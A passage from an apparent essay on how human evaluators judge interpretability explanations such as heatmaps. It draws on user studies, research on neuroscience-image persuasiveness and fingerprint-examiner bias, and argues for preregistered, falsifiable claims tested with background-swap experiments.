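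The choice of heatmap method seems to matter little for trust. In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) showed 166 graduates in information and communication technology heatmaps of an image classifier, made with Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation, or LIME, which alters parts of a photograph and records how the output changes. Each graduate saw maps from only one method. Trust in the classifier did not differ significantly between the groups, and the confidence intervals exclude differences of more than about 0.4 on a five-point scale. Graduates who saw guided backpropagation maps trusted the classifier about as much as those who saw Grad-CAM maps, even though guided backpropagation's maps had stayed the same when Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's weights.

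Every participant in that experiment saw heatmaps, so it cannot show whether heatmaps raise trust. Kares and colleagues cite a review of experiments that compared explanations with random ones or with none. Only about half of those experiments found that explanations increased trust.

People say they value explanations. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) asked 950 Mechanical Turk workers how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be before they chose it over a model with them. The average answer was 6.2% for low-risk uses such as identifying birds and 10.9% for high-risk uses such as driving. The question was hypothetical, so the answers may overstate how much accuracy people would give up in practice.

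### Belief in the explanation

After the age-guessing task, Chu and colleagues asked workers how easy the explanations were to understand and whether they seemed reasonable. On a scale from 1 to 7, real heatmaps scored 5.37, heatmaps from the network with the altered backgrounds 5.05, and random blobs 4.71. People noticed a small difference, but they still rated blobs that had nothing to do with the photograph above the middle of the scale. The scores are harder to interpret because the question asked about two things at once, and a blob can be easy to understand without being reasonable.

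The workers' comments show that people can doubt an explanation and still trust the model. One worker who had seen random heatmaps wrote that the network did badly at recognising faces, but "the ages sound mostly correct so i sort of went with it". Another described some of the highlighted regions as "totally out of whack". Both had noticed the fault in the heatmap, which a researcher would have missed by measuring only how far people followed the network.

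The real heatmaps may also have been less faithful than they looked, which would make the small gap between them and the random ones less surprising. Chu and colleagues made the real heatmaps with integrated gradients and ignored plus and minus signs, and such unsigned maps had changed little in Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation test.

More material can make people more satisfied with an explanation even when none of it helps them. In the bar exam experiment, satisfaction averaged 34.2 in the group that saw everything and 26.4 in the other two groups, although none of the additional material showed that the model used only race and gender.

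Kim and colleagues found almost no correlation between how well a Grad-CAM heatmap matched the position of the object and how confident people were in the model's prediction. The participants had little knowledge of machine learning, and an auditor who has just read that the model "looks at the bird" may well pay more attention to where the colour falls. Still, the result is a reason to test whether heatmaps are more convincing when they fall on the object before building safeguards on that assumption.

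### Noticing when the model is wrong

Kim and colleagues ran 19 small studies of four explanation methods, with 50 people in each. In one kind of task, people saw a photograph and an explanation of the model's prediction, and judged whether the prediction was right. Many of the photographs showed birds from 200 species. The researchers hid the species names so that people had to rely on the explanation instead of their own knowledge.

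With Grad-CAM heatmaps, people believed 72.4% of the correct predictions about birds and 67.2% of the incorrect ones. The likelihood ratio is

$$\frac{0.724}{0.672}\approx 1.08$$

so if half of the predictions were correct to begin with, learning that a person believed one would raise the probability that it was correct only from 50% to 52%. This is slightly worse than the invented figures used earlier for convincing heatmaps, which gave a ratio of 1.125. ProtoPNet did best. It is a classifier that explains itself by matching parts of a photograph to patches from its training images, and people believed 73.2% of its correct predictions and 53.6% of its incorrect ones, a ratio of about 1.37.

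Kim and colleagues attribute these results to confirmation bias, the tendency to accept what fits one's existing beliefs, but their experiment does not establish this. It had no group without explanations, so people may simply tend to say yes when asked whether a prediction is right. A faithful heatmap can also look normal when the prediction is wrong. For example, if a network relies on the bill but mistakes one species of gull for another, the heatmap would mark the bill.

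Another task avoids the problem of people saying yes by asking them to pick the correct prediction from four options for the same photograph, each with its own heatmap. With Grad-CAM, people chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the model had been right about the bird, but only 26.4% of the time when it had been wrong, close to the 25% expected from guessing. When asked instead which prediction the model had made, they were right 53.6% of the time even when the model was wrong. The heatmaps therefore helped people identify the model's prediction, but barely helped them judge whether it was correct.

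People are poor judges of how much they have understood. In the studies by Kim and colleagues, participants rated their understanding of the method at 3.8 out of 5 after finishing the task, and at 3.5 after seeing their scores. Kares and colleagues gave their graduates a text about heatmaps, a short test and two worked examples, after which 96% agreed that they understood well how to evaluate a classifier with heatmaps. The graduates then estimated how often the classifier was right about each of twelve kinds of object. With Grad-CAM, their estimates were off by 18 percentage points on average. They also predicted which photographs the classifier would get right, and were wrong 37% of the time. Estimates were 2.2 points worse with guided backpropagation and 3.2 points worse with LIME, even though people had trusted all three methods about equally.

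Before collecting data, Kares and colleagues registered the prediction that people would both prefer guided backpropagation and do best with it, reasoning that human vision favours edges. Neither happened, but guided backpropagation scored best on four of the seven mathematical measures they used to evaluate the heatmaps. Ranking the methods by any of those four measures would therefore have produced a different winner from the human results.

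In the bar exam experiment, extra detail made people less likely to see what was wrong with the model. Of the 28 participants with the least material, 12 wrote that they had noticed a problem with race or gender, and fewer did so in each of the other groups. In their answers to direct questions about bias, the groups differed significantly on race but not on gender, bias in general or ethics. Nobody worked out exactly how the model made its predictions.

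Explanations can also help people understand a bad model. González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, worked with language models that answer a question by picking out words from a Wikipedia passage. They trained one model to always choose the first place in the passage where the last word of the question appeared. They then asked Mechanical Turk workers (123 across all conditions) to predict its answers. Without explanations, the workers predicted this model's answer only 16% of the time, and gave the correct answer to the question 48% of the time, as if they expected the model to be right. When the ten words that most influenced the model were highlighted in the passage, they predicted its answer 58% or 69% of the time, depending on the highlighting method. Some of this gain may be trivial, since the highlighted words could include the answer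 itself.

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of by its logic. For example, it is valid to argue that if all birds are animals, and no animals can fly, then no birds can fly. People reject this argument more often than the same argument about cats because they know that birds fly. González and colleagues argue that belief bias distorts tests of explanations. If a model mostly gives the answers that people would give, people can predict its answers well without learning anything from the explanation.

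The ranking of the two highlighting methods did depend on the model. Integrated gradients helped people more with a good model (84% against 79% for plain gradients), but plain gradients helped more with the absurd one (69% against 58%). In a further experiment, 48 workers saw highlights from two models side by side and chose the better model. With integrated gradients, they were right 95% of the time when the alternative was the absurd model, but only 52% of the time, close to chance, when it was a mediocre one. With plain gradients, the figures were 89% and 85%. An auditor who can spot a classifier that relies on a corner of the image may therefore still miss one that relies on both the bird and the water.

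### The case of the brain images

Psychologists spent years studying a similar question about pictures of the brain. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2008 study by Weisberg and colleagues. Participants read about a psychological finding, such as that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it, and then rated an explanation of it. Good explanations gave a reason for the finding, while bad ones only restated it. Some explanations of each kind also included an irrelevant remark about the brain, such as that scans had linked the effect to the frontal lobes.

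In this study, which used no pictures, the irrelevant remark made bad explanations more satisfying to 81 novices and 22 students in a neuroscience class. It did not have this effect on 48 experts, who liked good explanations less when the remark was included.

In the same year, McCabe and Castel tested the effect of pictures in three experiments, which Racine, Sattler and Escande (2017) summarise in *Free Will and the Brain Disease Model of Addiction*. Readers thought the reasoning in an article about brain research was better when the article came with a brain image than when it came with a bar chart. A brain image also did better than a more complex map of brain activity, so visual complexity alone did not explain the result. In the third experiment, readers of a news article about lie detection agreed more with its conclusion if they had seen a brain image.

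The idea that brain images are persuasive spread quickly, and authors in medicine, education and law repeated it in stronger terms than McCabe and Castel had used. Michael, Newman and colleagues also believed it and tried to build on it. When that failed, they repeated McCabe and Castel's third experiment ten times, with 1,971 people in all, and reported the results in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image* (2013). When they combined their data with the original data, the estimated effect of the image was 0.07 points on a four-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.14), compared with 0.26 in the original experiment.

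In one of the ten experiments, with 68 members of the public, the effect was 0.32 and just reached statistical significance. In the largest, with 529 students, it was 0.04. The 68-person experiment alone would have been publishable as evidence that images sway people.

Michael and colleagues also repeated Weisberg's experiment five times, using only bad explanations. Weisberg's effect held up, at 0.40 points on a seven-point scale. They warn against comparing the two results directly, because the article about lie detection already contained much neuroscience, and readers may have been swayed by the text before they looked at the picture. Still, Hook and Farah reached a similar conclusion in their own experiments. According to Munoz, writing for the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, they found that neuroscience may be especially persuasive, but not necessarily because of the images.

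Brain images may still persuade in some circumstances. In experiments by Schweitzer and colleagues, the image raised ratings only when people had first seen a version without it. KNKX (2013), a public radio station, reported on these experiments and suggested that images might have an effect when they are salient and people have little else to go on. Racine and colleagues later showed 2,378 Germans a text about addiction and the brain, a brain image, both or neither, and asked how much free will they attributed to people with an addiction. The effects were modest, and people's education and knowledge of neuroscience mattered more than what they were shown.

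The effect of irrelevant text has held up better, but it also varies. Väth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 60 experiments with 13,800 people, which found a mild effect on laypeople. Their own online study of 430 people found that irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings mainly among those with less expertise. Ratings in that study differed across the 18 psychological findings about as much as they did between good and bad explanations. Their classroom experiment ran from 2008 to 2022 with 887 students and used a single example. There, irrelevant neuroscience lowered the rating of a good explanation from 0.83 to 0.28 on a scale from −2 to 2, and the pattern became stable only after about 400 students.

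People's existing beliefs may matter more than any general appeal of neuroscience. Scurich and Shniderman (2014), in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, had 150 people read about an invented brain-scanning study of whether the death penalty deters crime. Supporters of the death penalty thought the neuroscience was better when the study found a deterrent effect, and opponents thought so when it found none. A second experiment, with 149 people and a study about abortion, showed the same pattern. An interpretability researcher with a favourite hypothesis might likewise find heatmaps more informative when they agree with it.

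The history of brain images is a reason to measure the appeal of explanation images instead of assuming it. A direct test would give some evaluators the team's claim with its heatmaps and others the same claim in words only, and compare how many in each group accept it. If 60% would accept the claim without heatmaps and 70% with them, the usual formula for detecting such a difference with 80% probability gives the number of people needed in each group:

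$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.6\times0.4+0.7\times0.3)}{(0.7-0.6)^2}\approx 353$$

That is easy to reach with online volunteers and very hard with professional auditors.

### Who took part

The experiments on AI explanations involved about 2,470 people, but hardly any of them did this kind of work for a living.

| Experiment | Participants | What they saw | Comparison group without an explanation |
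|---|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues | 1,058 online workers | Heatmaps of faces | Yes |
| Kim and colleagues | 950 online workers | Heatmaps and matched image patches | No |
| González and colleagues | 123 and 48 online workers | Highlighted words | Only in the experiment with 123 |
| Kares and colleagues | 166 technology graduates | Heatmaps | No |
| Correll and colleagues | 83 online participants | Statistics, charts and profiles | No, but one group saw very little |
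| Lakkaraju and Bastani | 41 law students | Lists of rules | No |

Only Chu and colleagues compared showing people pictures of what a network relies on with showing them no picture, and they found no significant effect on trust. The clearest cases of misplaced trust come from rule lists and from displays that mixed charts with text. The claim that heatmaps in particular make people trust a model too much therefore has limited direct support.

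None of these experiments was designed to recruit interpretability researchers or auditors. On average, the workers in the studies by Kim and colleagues rated their knowledge of machine learning between having heard of it and knowing the basics. About half of the technology graduates had no experience with heatmaps of this kind, and six (3.6%) reported a lot.

Specialists may be harder to mislead, but they are not immune. The neuroscience experts in Weisberg's study were not swayed by irrelevant remarks about the brain, and González and colleagues suggest that engineers might get more out of integrated gradients than the workers in their study did. But some of the neuroscience experts surveyed by Väth and colleagues gave high ratings to explanations that only restated the finding, and context can sway even forensic examiners with years of training. AI judges can also be misled, so using them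 instead of people would not solve the problem.

Specialists also work under different conditions from participants in the Grad-CAM studies by Kim and colleagues, who spent 6.9 minutes on average and had no stake in the answer. An auditor may spend days on a classifier and can ask for further experiments, but may also have a client waiting for approval. An author has often spent months on the hypothesis that the heatmaps are meant to support. Nobody has measured the combined effect of these conditions, so the results from online workers are a poor basis for predicting what an auditor would do with the twelve heatmaps.

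## What studies of forensic examiners found about expectation and error

Fingerprint examiners are a better model for the auditor than online workers are, because they judge blurred images for a living and other people act on their verdicts. Psychologists have given some examiners misleading information to test how it affects their judgments, and investigators worked out ridge by ridge how one notorious mistake had happened.

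### The Mayfield case

In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed 193 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and sent images of it to the FBI. An FBI examiner marked seven points where a ridge in the print ended or split, then searched a database covering more than 47 million people for similar arrangements. One of the candidates was Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. The examiner declared a match, and two FBI colleagues and a court-appointed expert agreed. Mayfield spent two weeks in custody. The FBI withdrew the match after Spanish police traced the print to an Algerian man named Daoud.

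Daoud's prints gave investigators the right answer, which examiners hardly ever have, so the US Department of Justice's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General, could check each feature the examiner had relied on. According to its *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification*, the examiner had charted 15 points as common to Mayfield's finger and the print from the bag. Ten of them corresponded to real features of Daoud's finger, which happened to have a ridge arrangement very similar to Mayfield's.

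Such a close resemblance is extremely rare, but searching a huge database makes finding one much more likely. The software returns the prints most like the one in question, which are also the ones most likely to confuse an examiner. A fingerprint examiner who had spent 14 years on a board that investigated errors told the watchdog that he had seen 25 to 30 false identifications, all but one after a computer search. A researcher who looks through 30,000 SAE features for one that responds to water birds runs a similar risk. If one unrelated feature in a thousand has a grid of top examples that looks right by chance, the search will turn up about 30.

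The other five points did not exist on Daoud's finger. They were blurred or ambiguous in the print from the bag, and there is no evidence that the examiner noticed them before he saw Mayfield's prints. He also changed his reading of five of the seven points he had marked for the search. He changed three splits to endings and one ending to a split, and he moved another ending by one ridge. Each change made his reading match Mayfield's print more closely, but four of the five original readings had been right.

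The DOJ Office of the Inspector General calls this circular reasoning. A clear print suggests a feature in the blurred one, and an examiner then counts that feature as evidence of a match. The examiner in this case said he habitually disregarded his first markings when comparing prints, and no rule required him to explain the changes. One case cannot show how often this happens, but the seven markings are unusually good evidence that it happened here, because they record what he saw before he had another print to compare.

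The auditor's heatmaps are similarly open to interpretation. Someone who has just read that the model looks at the bird may count a highlighted cell on the waterline as bird rather than water. Twelve heatmaps read this way would seem to confirm the claim twelve times, even though the person read them that way because of the claim.

The FBI examiners also relied on tiny details such as pores and dots between ridges. One examiner found a particular pair of dots "very persuasive". The dots appear in one impression of Mayfield's finger but not in another from the same day, nor in prints from a 1985 arrest. None of the details matched Daoud's prints. The examiners cited the ones that agreed with Mayfield's print and apparently attributed the rest to normal variation.

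In mid-April, the Spanish police reported that their own comparison was negative. The FBI examiners said they were absolutely confident before finding out why the Spanish disagreed. They had not known Mayfield's religion when they made the match, but they later learned that he was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General mainly blames the similarity of the prints and the laboratory's overconfidence for the failure to catch the error, but thinks that what the examiners learned about Mayfield probably contributed.

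### Experiments with misleading context

Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, used the Mayfield case to test five fingerprint examiners with an average of 17 years' experience. The examiners had agreed to be tested at some point in the following year but did not know when. A colleague handed each of them a pair of prints and said it was the pair that the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid case. Each pair was actually one that the same examiner had declared a match about five years earlier, in a real investigation. Two other experts, who knew nothing about the study, had confirmed all five matches.

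The examiners were told to ignore the story and judge only the prints. Three now called their pair a definite non-match, one found too little information to decide, and one still called theirs a match. Pacific Standard's *Bias and the Big Fingerprint Dust-Up* reports that Charlton, who ran a British police fingerprint laboratory, had been certain that nobody would change their mind and had urged Dror not to waste his time.

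With only five people, the 95% confidence interval for the share who would change their verdict runs from 28% to over 99%. The experiment also had no group that looked again without a story. Examiners may contradict themselves anyway, since they rely on expertise and not on a numerical standard, as *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* points out. Still, chance is an unlikely explanation. If examiners changed one verdict in ten for no particular reason, the probability that at least four out of five would do so is

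$$5\,(0.1)^4(0.9)+(0.1)^5\approx 0.0005$$

A more serious limitation is that the colleague's story was so strong. The prints in the FBI's famous mistake did not match, so believing the story gave an examiner good reason to look for differences. The experiment shows that context can override an examiner's reading of the prints, but not how much ordinary case information affects that reading.

Dror and Charlton tested the effect of more ordinary context the same year, such as a suspect's confession or alibi. They gave six examiners eight pairs of prints each. Stewart and Kukucka (2025) report in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* that the examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgements in response, which is at most eight of the 48.

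Later researchers tested other kinds of examiner. Glinda Cooper and Vanessa Meterko of the Innocence Project, which tries to free wrongly convicted people, reviewed 29 studies in 14 disciplines in 2019 and summarised the review for CSAFE, a US centre for forensic statistics. Eleven of the studies are about fingerprints. Among the studies of practitioners and trainees, information about the suspect or the crime influenced conclusions in 9 of the 11 that tested this. Knowing an earlier verdict influenced conclusions in all 4 studies that tested it, and how examiners received the samples for comparison also influenced conclusions in all 4 studies that tested it.

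Cooper and Meterko judged two of the 29 studies too flawed to be useful. The other 27 make it hard to argue that forensic training makes examiners immune to bias, but a count of positive results doesn't show how large the effect is. The count can also mislead if studies that find no effect are less likely to be published, as the brain-image experiments illustrate.

Stewart and Kukucka's own experiment gives a better idea of how large the effect is, although its 149 participants were members of the public. The participants compared a culprit's face from a surveillance camera with three similar faces that a facial-recognition program had supposedly found. They rated each face's similarity to the culprit's from 1 to 7 and said which one, if any, was the culprit. The culprit was never among the three, so the right answer was always "none of them".

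In one task, each face came with a randomly assigned biography. Of the 148 participants, 84 (57%) wrongly picked someone. Of these, 43 picked the man described as having committed similar crimes, 22 picked the man described as having been in prison at the time, and 19 picked the man described as having served in the Coast Guard. If the biographies had made no difference, about 28 people would have picked each man. The description of similar crimes therefore led to about 15 extra choices, or one for every ten participants. That is a better estimate of the bias than the 57%, which also reflects how willing people were to pick anybody.

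In the other task, the faces came with similarity scores of 98, 90 and 84, supposedly from the program. 74% of participants picked someone, but they spread their choices almost evenly over the three faces. Only their similarity ratings followed the scores, averaging 4.21, 3.58 and 3.20. That result is uncertain, because the score of 98 always went to the first face, and people may have favoured whichever face came first. The comparison also doesn't show that stories sway people more than numbers do, since the men were Black in the first task and white in the second, and most participants were white.

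Stewart and Kukucka also describe an experiment in which professional fingerprint examiners received shuffled lists of candidates from a database search. The examiners spent more time on whichever print was at the top and more often declared it a match. Interpretability researchers who work through a ranked list of SAE features might do the same.

### Eight sources of bias

*Biased and Biasing* (Dror, 2025) traces bias to eight sources. Three come from the case, four from the person judging it and one from human nature. Dror writes only about the legal system, so the interpretability counterparts in this table are proposals, not findings.

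| Source | Example from the legal system | Interpretability counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Data | A horrific crime provokes anger | Weak: a feature that seems to represent deception may alarm an evaluator, but a duck will not |
| Reference materials | An examiner sees the suspect's print before studying the one from the crime scene | An evaluator reads the claim or the feature's label before looking at the image |
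| Contextual information | An examiner knows the suspect's criminal record | An evaluator knows the authors' reputation or a colleague's opinion |
| Base rate | A pathologist expects homicide because similar deaths were homicides | An auditor expects a claim to be true because earlier ones were |
| Organisational factors | Experts lean towards the side that hired them | The developer pays the auditor |
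| Training and education | Police learn to presume that a suspect is guilty | Students learn from textbook heatmaps that land neatly on the object |
| Personal factors | A detective was once the victim of a similar crime | A researcher has spent months on a hypothesis |
| Human nature | People attend selectively and want a case closed | The same, for any human evaluator |

Some of this information is useful. An auditor who knows that most claims of this kind have been sound should start out more confident. But if that confidence changes what the auditor sees in the heatmaps, the same information is counted twice.

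Suppose the team's covering letter doubles the odds that its claim is true, and a favourable reading of the heatmaps would triple them if the auditor had not seen the letter. Starting from even odds, multiplying the two gives odds of $2\times3=6$ to 1, or a probability of 86%. But if the auditor would have read almost any heatmap favourably after such a letter, the reading adds almost nothing, and the probability should stay close to 67%. Dror describes the same double counting in court. A DNA examiner learns that a witness has identified the suspect and reads an unclear DNA sample accordingly. The jury then hears from both the witness and the examiner, and treats their evidence as independent.

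Experience does not protect people from such effects, according to Dror, though many believe it does. Experts have learned what to look for and what to skip, which makes them efficient but also gives them stronger expectations. He thinks willpower is equally ineffective, because these processes run automatically and people can't observe them in themselves. Trying to suppress a bias may even strengthen it. The four examiners who changed their verdicts in 2006 had all been instructed to ignore the story.

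The evidence that experts are as vulnerable as novices is weaker than Dror suggests. Stewart and Kukucka cite what they call the only direct comparison, in which misleading information affected crime scene investigators and students equally. But a 2009 experiment on checking fingerprint verdicts also compared experts and novices, and context affected the novices more. Dror and colleagues were more hopeful in 2006. They saw the one examiner whose judgment did not change as proof that greater objectivity is possible, and recommended better selection and training alongside better procedures. Expertise may well help somewhat, but an evaluator who relies on it alone cannot know whether it has prevented bias.

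### How accurate examiners are

Examiners who are open to bias can still be very accurate. In 2011, the FBI and Noblis, a nonprofit research organisation, published a test of 169 fingerprint examiners. Each compared about 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744 that included deliberately difficult ones. Zarwell and Dutton, in *The History and Legacy of the Latent Fingerprint Black Box Study*, report six false matches in 4,083 comparisons of prints from different people, a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The examiners erred more often on the side of caution, wrongly ruling out 7.5% of the pairs that did match.

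This result is compatible with Dror's because the studies measured different things. The FBI and Noblis measured how often examiners were right when given prints without a story, while Dror measured how often they changed their minds when given a misleading one. The auditor works under conditions closer to Dror's, because the covering letter includes the expected answer.

Error rates also depend on how researchers treat undecided answers. In a similar test of handwriting examiners, the researchers reported 114 false matches in 3,713 decisions, or 3.1%. Kukucka (2022) objects in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates* that they in effect counted "inconclusive" as correct. Leaving those answers out raises the rate to 3.6%. An evaluator of heatmaps could get a low error rate in the same way by answering "can't tell" most of the time.

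Bias probably matters most when the evidence is unclear. In an earlier experiment that Dror and colleagues describe, emotional case material made students more likely to see a match between ambiguous prints but had little effect when the answer was obvious. Stewart and Kukucka cite similar findings for difficult fingerprints, distorted bite marks and inconclusive polygraph charts. If the same holds for explanation images, people's reading of a coarse heatmap with its edge on the waterline is more open to bias than their reading of one that plainly highlights an empty corner.

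A newer experiment complicates these findings. In *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, Curley, Breese and colleagues (2025) showed 195 members of the public short videos of people walking down a corridor. After most videos, participants read that someone with exceptional face-recognition ability had or had not matched the person to a photograph. They then saw the photograph and decided for themselves whether it showed the same person. They were right about 83% of the time when the supposed expert was right, and about 76% when the expert was wrong.

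Sharper videos made people more accurate overall but did not significantly change the expert's influence on their accuracy. People who scored better on a face-memory test were no better at resisting that influence, but only one participant scored high enough to count as exceptional, so the experiment provides little evidence about real specialists.

Curley and colleagues' figures also illustrate the main objection to the research on bias, that context often makes people more accurate. When the photograph showed a different person, participants did better after a correct statement from the expert than after no statement. Most suspects who confess are presumably guilty, so an examiner who takes a confession into account might make fewer mistakes. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* contrasts this argument with a mathematical analysis by Bill Thompson, who shows that context can greatly increase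 the risk of convicting an innocent person if it leads examiners to accept weaker evidence of a match.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an examiner rates the similarity of two prints, and the ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 3 for prints from the same finger and on 0 for prints from different fingers. The examiner declares a match above 2.5. A confession then makes the examiner a little less strict, and the threshold falls to 2. The share of true matches that the examiner recognises rises from 69% to 84%, but the false-positive rate rises from 0.6% to 2.3%. The likelihood ratio of a "match" verdict falls by two thirds:

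$$\frac{0.691}{0.0062}\approx 111\quad\longrightarrow\quad\frac{0.841}{0.0228}\approx 37$$

An examiner who knows about the confession misses fewer guilty people, but the verdict is much weaker evidence, and the court will hear about the confession anyway. Similarly, the conservation agency already knows that the team believes its claim, and is paying the auditor to check it independently.

### Where the comparison breaks down

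None of these experiments involved explanation images, so the results apply to interpretability only as far as the two kinds of work are alike. The most important difference is that an auditor can run experiments instead of waiting for the right answer to turn up, as it did when the Spanish police found Daoud. Besides altering photographs, the auditor can build a control model, one known to lack the claimed property. This could be a second classifier trained on photographs in which only the background predicts the label. If the second classifier's Grad-CAM maps also centre on the birds, the team's twelve heatmaps are no evidence for the team's claim.

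Experiments leave room for judgement too. Suppose the auditor pastes ducks onto lawns and many of the labels change. The team might reply that the pasting left visible outlines, which confused the classifier. That could be true or just an excuse. The FBI examiners explained an obvious difference between the two prints by assuming that the finger had touched the bag twice, but the DOJ Office of the Inspector General found too little evidence for that assumption.

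Under Interpol's guidance for fingerprint examiners, an examiner who dismisses a difference because that part of the print is unclear should not count a similarity in an equally unclear part. By the same rule, if the team discounts the pasted ducks whose labels changed, it cannot cite the ones whose labels stayed the same.

A deeper difference is that a fingerprint comes from one finger, while several explanations can be true of one network. Let $b$ be 1 if a photograph contains a duck's bill and 0 otherwise, let $w$ do the same for water, and suppose the classifier computes

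$$f(b,w)=\max(b,w)$$

and answers "water bird" when the result is 1. For a duck on a pond, the bill alone is enough and so is the water alone. Removing either one changes nothing, so a test that covers one part of the photograph at a time would suggest that neither matters. Two evaluators could reach opposite conclusions about this classifier without either having misread the evidence, which cannot happen when two examiners disagree about whose finger left a print.

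A false-positive rate like the 0.1% for fingerprints therefore has no meaning for a claim as loose as "it looks at the bird". The claim has to be specific enough that a test could show it is wrong. For example, the team could claim that replacing the water with grass in 500 photographs of ducks will change fewer than 25 of the model's labels.

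## Writing down the claim before looking at the images

Preregistration means that, before seeing any data from a test, researchers write down the claim, the test and the result that would refute the claim. A hypothetical team that says only that its heatmaps highlight the bird has not predicted how the classifier will behave.

Researchers have often not tested the claims they base on visual explanations. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) collected 46 claims that 11 papers had based on saliency maps of AI agents playing Atari video games. Only three came with further experimental evidence. One claim was that an agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy, and it is hard to think of a result that would disprove this.

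Atrey and colleagues then tested some claims of this kind. In Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, the heatmap highlighted the area around a gap in the bricks, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at gaps. If so, the highlight should have stayed with the gap when they shifted the bricks sideways, but it weakened when the gap moved left and strengthened when the gap moved right. In Amidar, a maze game, the heatmaps often highlighted the displayed score. Altering the score in four ways made the agent play worse, to differing degrees, but the heatmaps stayed much the same, so an evaluator who saw only the heatmaps would have missed the change in play.

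### From an impression to a testable claim

Atrey and colleagues recommend stating what the heatmap highlights, what the network has supposedly learned, and what behaviour should follow. For the bird classifier, the claim might be that the heatmaps highlight the bird, so the classifier has learned to recognise birds by their bodies and will still label a duck on a lawn "water bird". Researchers can check that prediction without a heatmap by showing the classifier photos of ducks on lawns.

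Leavitt and Morcos offer a broader framework in which researchers test specific hypotheses about causes, measure results instead of judging them by eye, and run experiments on people if a method is meant to inform people. They also advise being more sceptical of an image the more intuitive it feels, and comparing it with a baseline. They show what a good hypothesis looks like by improving a bad one in steps, using the example of neurons that respond to one feature, such as curves. The bird versions below are invented.

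| Strength | Hypothesis about neurons | Bird version | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very weak | Such neurons are the foundation of the network's function | The bird is the basis of the classifier's decisions | No result could contradict it |
| Weak | If such neurons matter, they should exist | If the bird matters, heatmaps should highlight it | It could come true for other reasons |
| Average | If the network needs them, removing them should lower accuracy | If the classifier needs the water, removing it should change labels | It gives no size and no rival explanation |
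| Strong | Removing them should lower accuracy in proportion to their selectivity, but removing patterns spread over many neurons should do more damage if the network relies on those instead | Replacing water with land should change hardly more labels than replacing it with other water if the classifier relies on the bird, and many more if it relies on the background | The team still has to say how many is "hardly more" |

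A numerical bar set beforehand settles that last point. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that a claim that misses such a bar has failed in a specific way, and whoever made it cannot quietly replace it with a weaker one. The paper sets no bars for feature visualisations because it considers them unfalsifiable. That seems too pessimistic, because if a synthesised image looks like a duck's bill, a researcher can predict how much more strongly the unit will respond to new photographs with bills than to those without.

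### Stating the assumptions

Even a numerical result supports a claim only under certain assumptions. *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) argues that interpretability papers seldom state theirs. A paper typically reports that an intervention changed the output, but a mechanism other than the one it proposes might have produced the same change. The assumptions that rule out these other mechanisms are called identification assumptions.

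Lin and Liu audited ten well-known papers on subjects such as circuits and SAEs. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six partly discussed them. None included what the audit counted as a full falsifiability test. Five treated a score, such as the effect of removing a component, as support for a causal claim without stating the assumptions separately, and three more partly did so. The other two were about how such methods fail.

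Lin and Liu picked the ten papers deliberately, and only one person coded them, so the counts are not estimates for the whole field. In a follow-up, two people coded 30 papers and again found no dedicated sections, but they read only abstracts and basic details, so they would have missed a section in the main text. The ten-paper audit, though small, is therefore better evidence that the sections are missing. In the follow-up, 19 or 26 of the 30 papers used a score in place of assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the coders' disagreements.

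Lin and Liu's remedy takes so little effort that it is worth adopting anyway. A paper should state in its abstract whether it makes a causal claim and name the strategy that supports it. The main text should number the paper's assumptions, give a test or possible counterexample for each, and explain what would change if they failed. Lin and Liu acknowledge that such sections could become boilerplate.

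For the bird classifier, one assumption is that editing a photograph affects the label only through the new background. Another is that the test photographs resemble those the agency will take. A third, which is doubtful, is that a classifier that relies on the background will change its label when the background changes. *The Margin Knows the Background* (Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta, 2026) found that swapping the backgrounds behind birds shifted the gap between a model's top two scores, a common measure of confidence. A background can shift this gap without changing the label, so the auditor should record the scores as well as the label.

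### The background-swap test

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, cut objects out of photographs and pasted them onto other backgrounds. They took some backgrounds from photographs of the same class of object and others from photographs of a random class. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet correctly classified 96.2% of the original photographs, 82.3% of those with a same-class background and 76.3% of those with a random-class background. Only the 6.0-point drop between the two edited sets measures the effect of a misleading background. The other 13.9 points were lost even when the new background suited the object, probably in large part because of the editing. Without the same-class photographs, an auditor might have blamed the background for the whole 19.9-point drop.

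The test has since become common, often on Waterbirds, a public collection that closely resembles the invented example. The makers of Waterbirds pasted cut-out birds onto land or water, and 95% of the training pictures pair the bird with its usual background (*Inference Dynamics*, 2026). *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) takes a new background from another picture in the collection and uses software to paint over the bird already there.

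To measure the effect of editing itself, *Shift-Reliance Alignment* also repainted patches without labelled objects in everyday photographs. This shifted two models' answers by 0.32 to 0.41 in log-odds, compared with 2.8 to 3.8 for erasing the object in question. But erased objects sometimes left traces such as shadows, and excluding those pictures lowered the measured reliance on context from 0.274 to 0.228.

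The team and the auditor could agree on this invented wording before either has seen a result:

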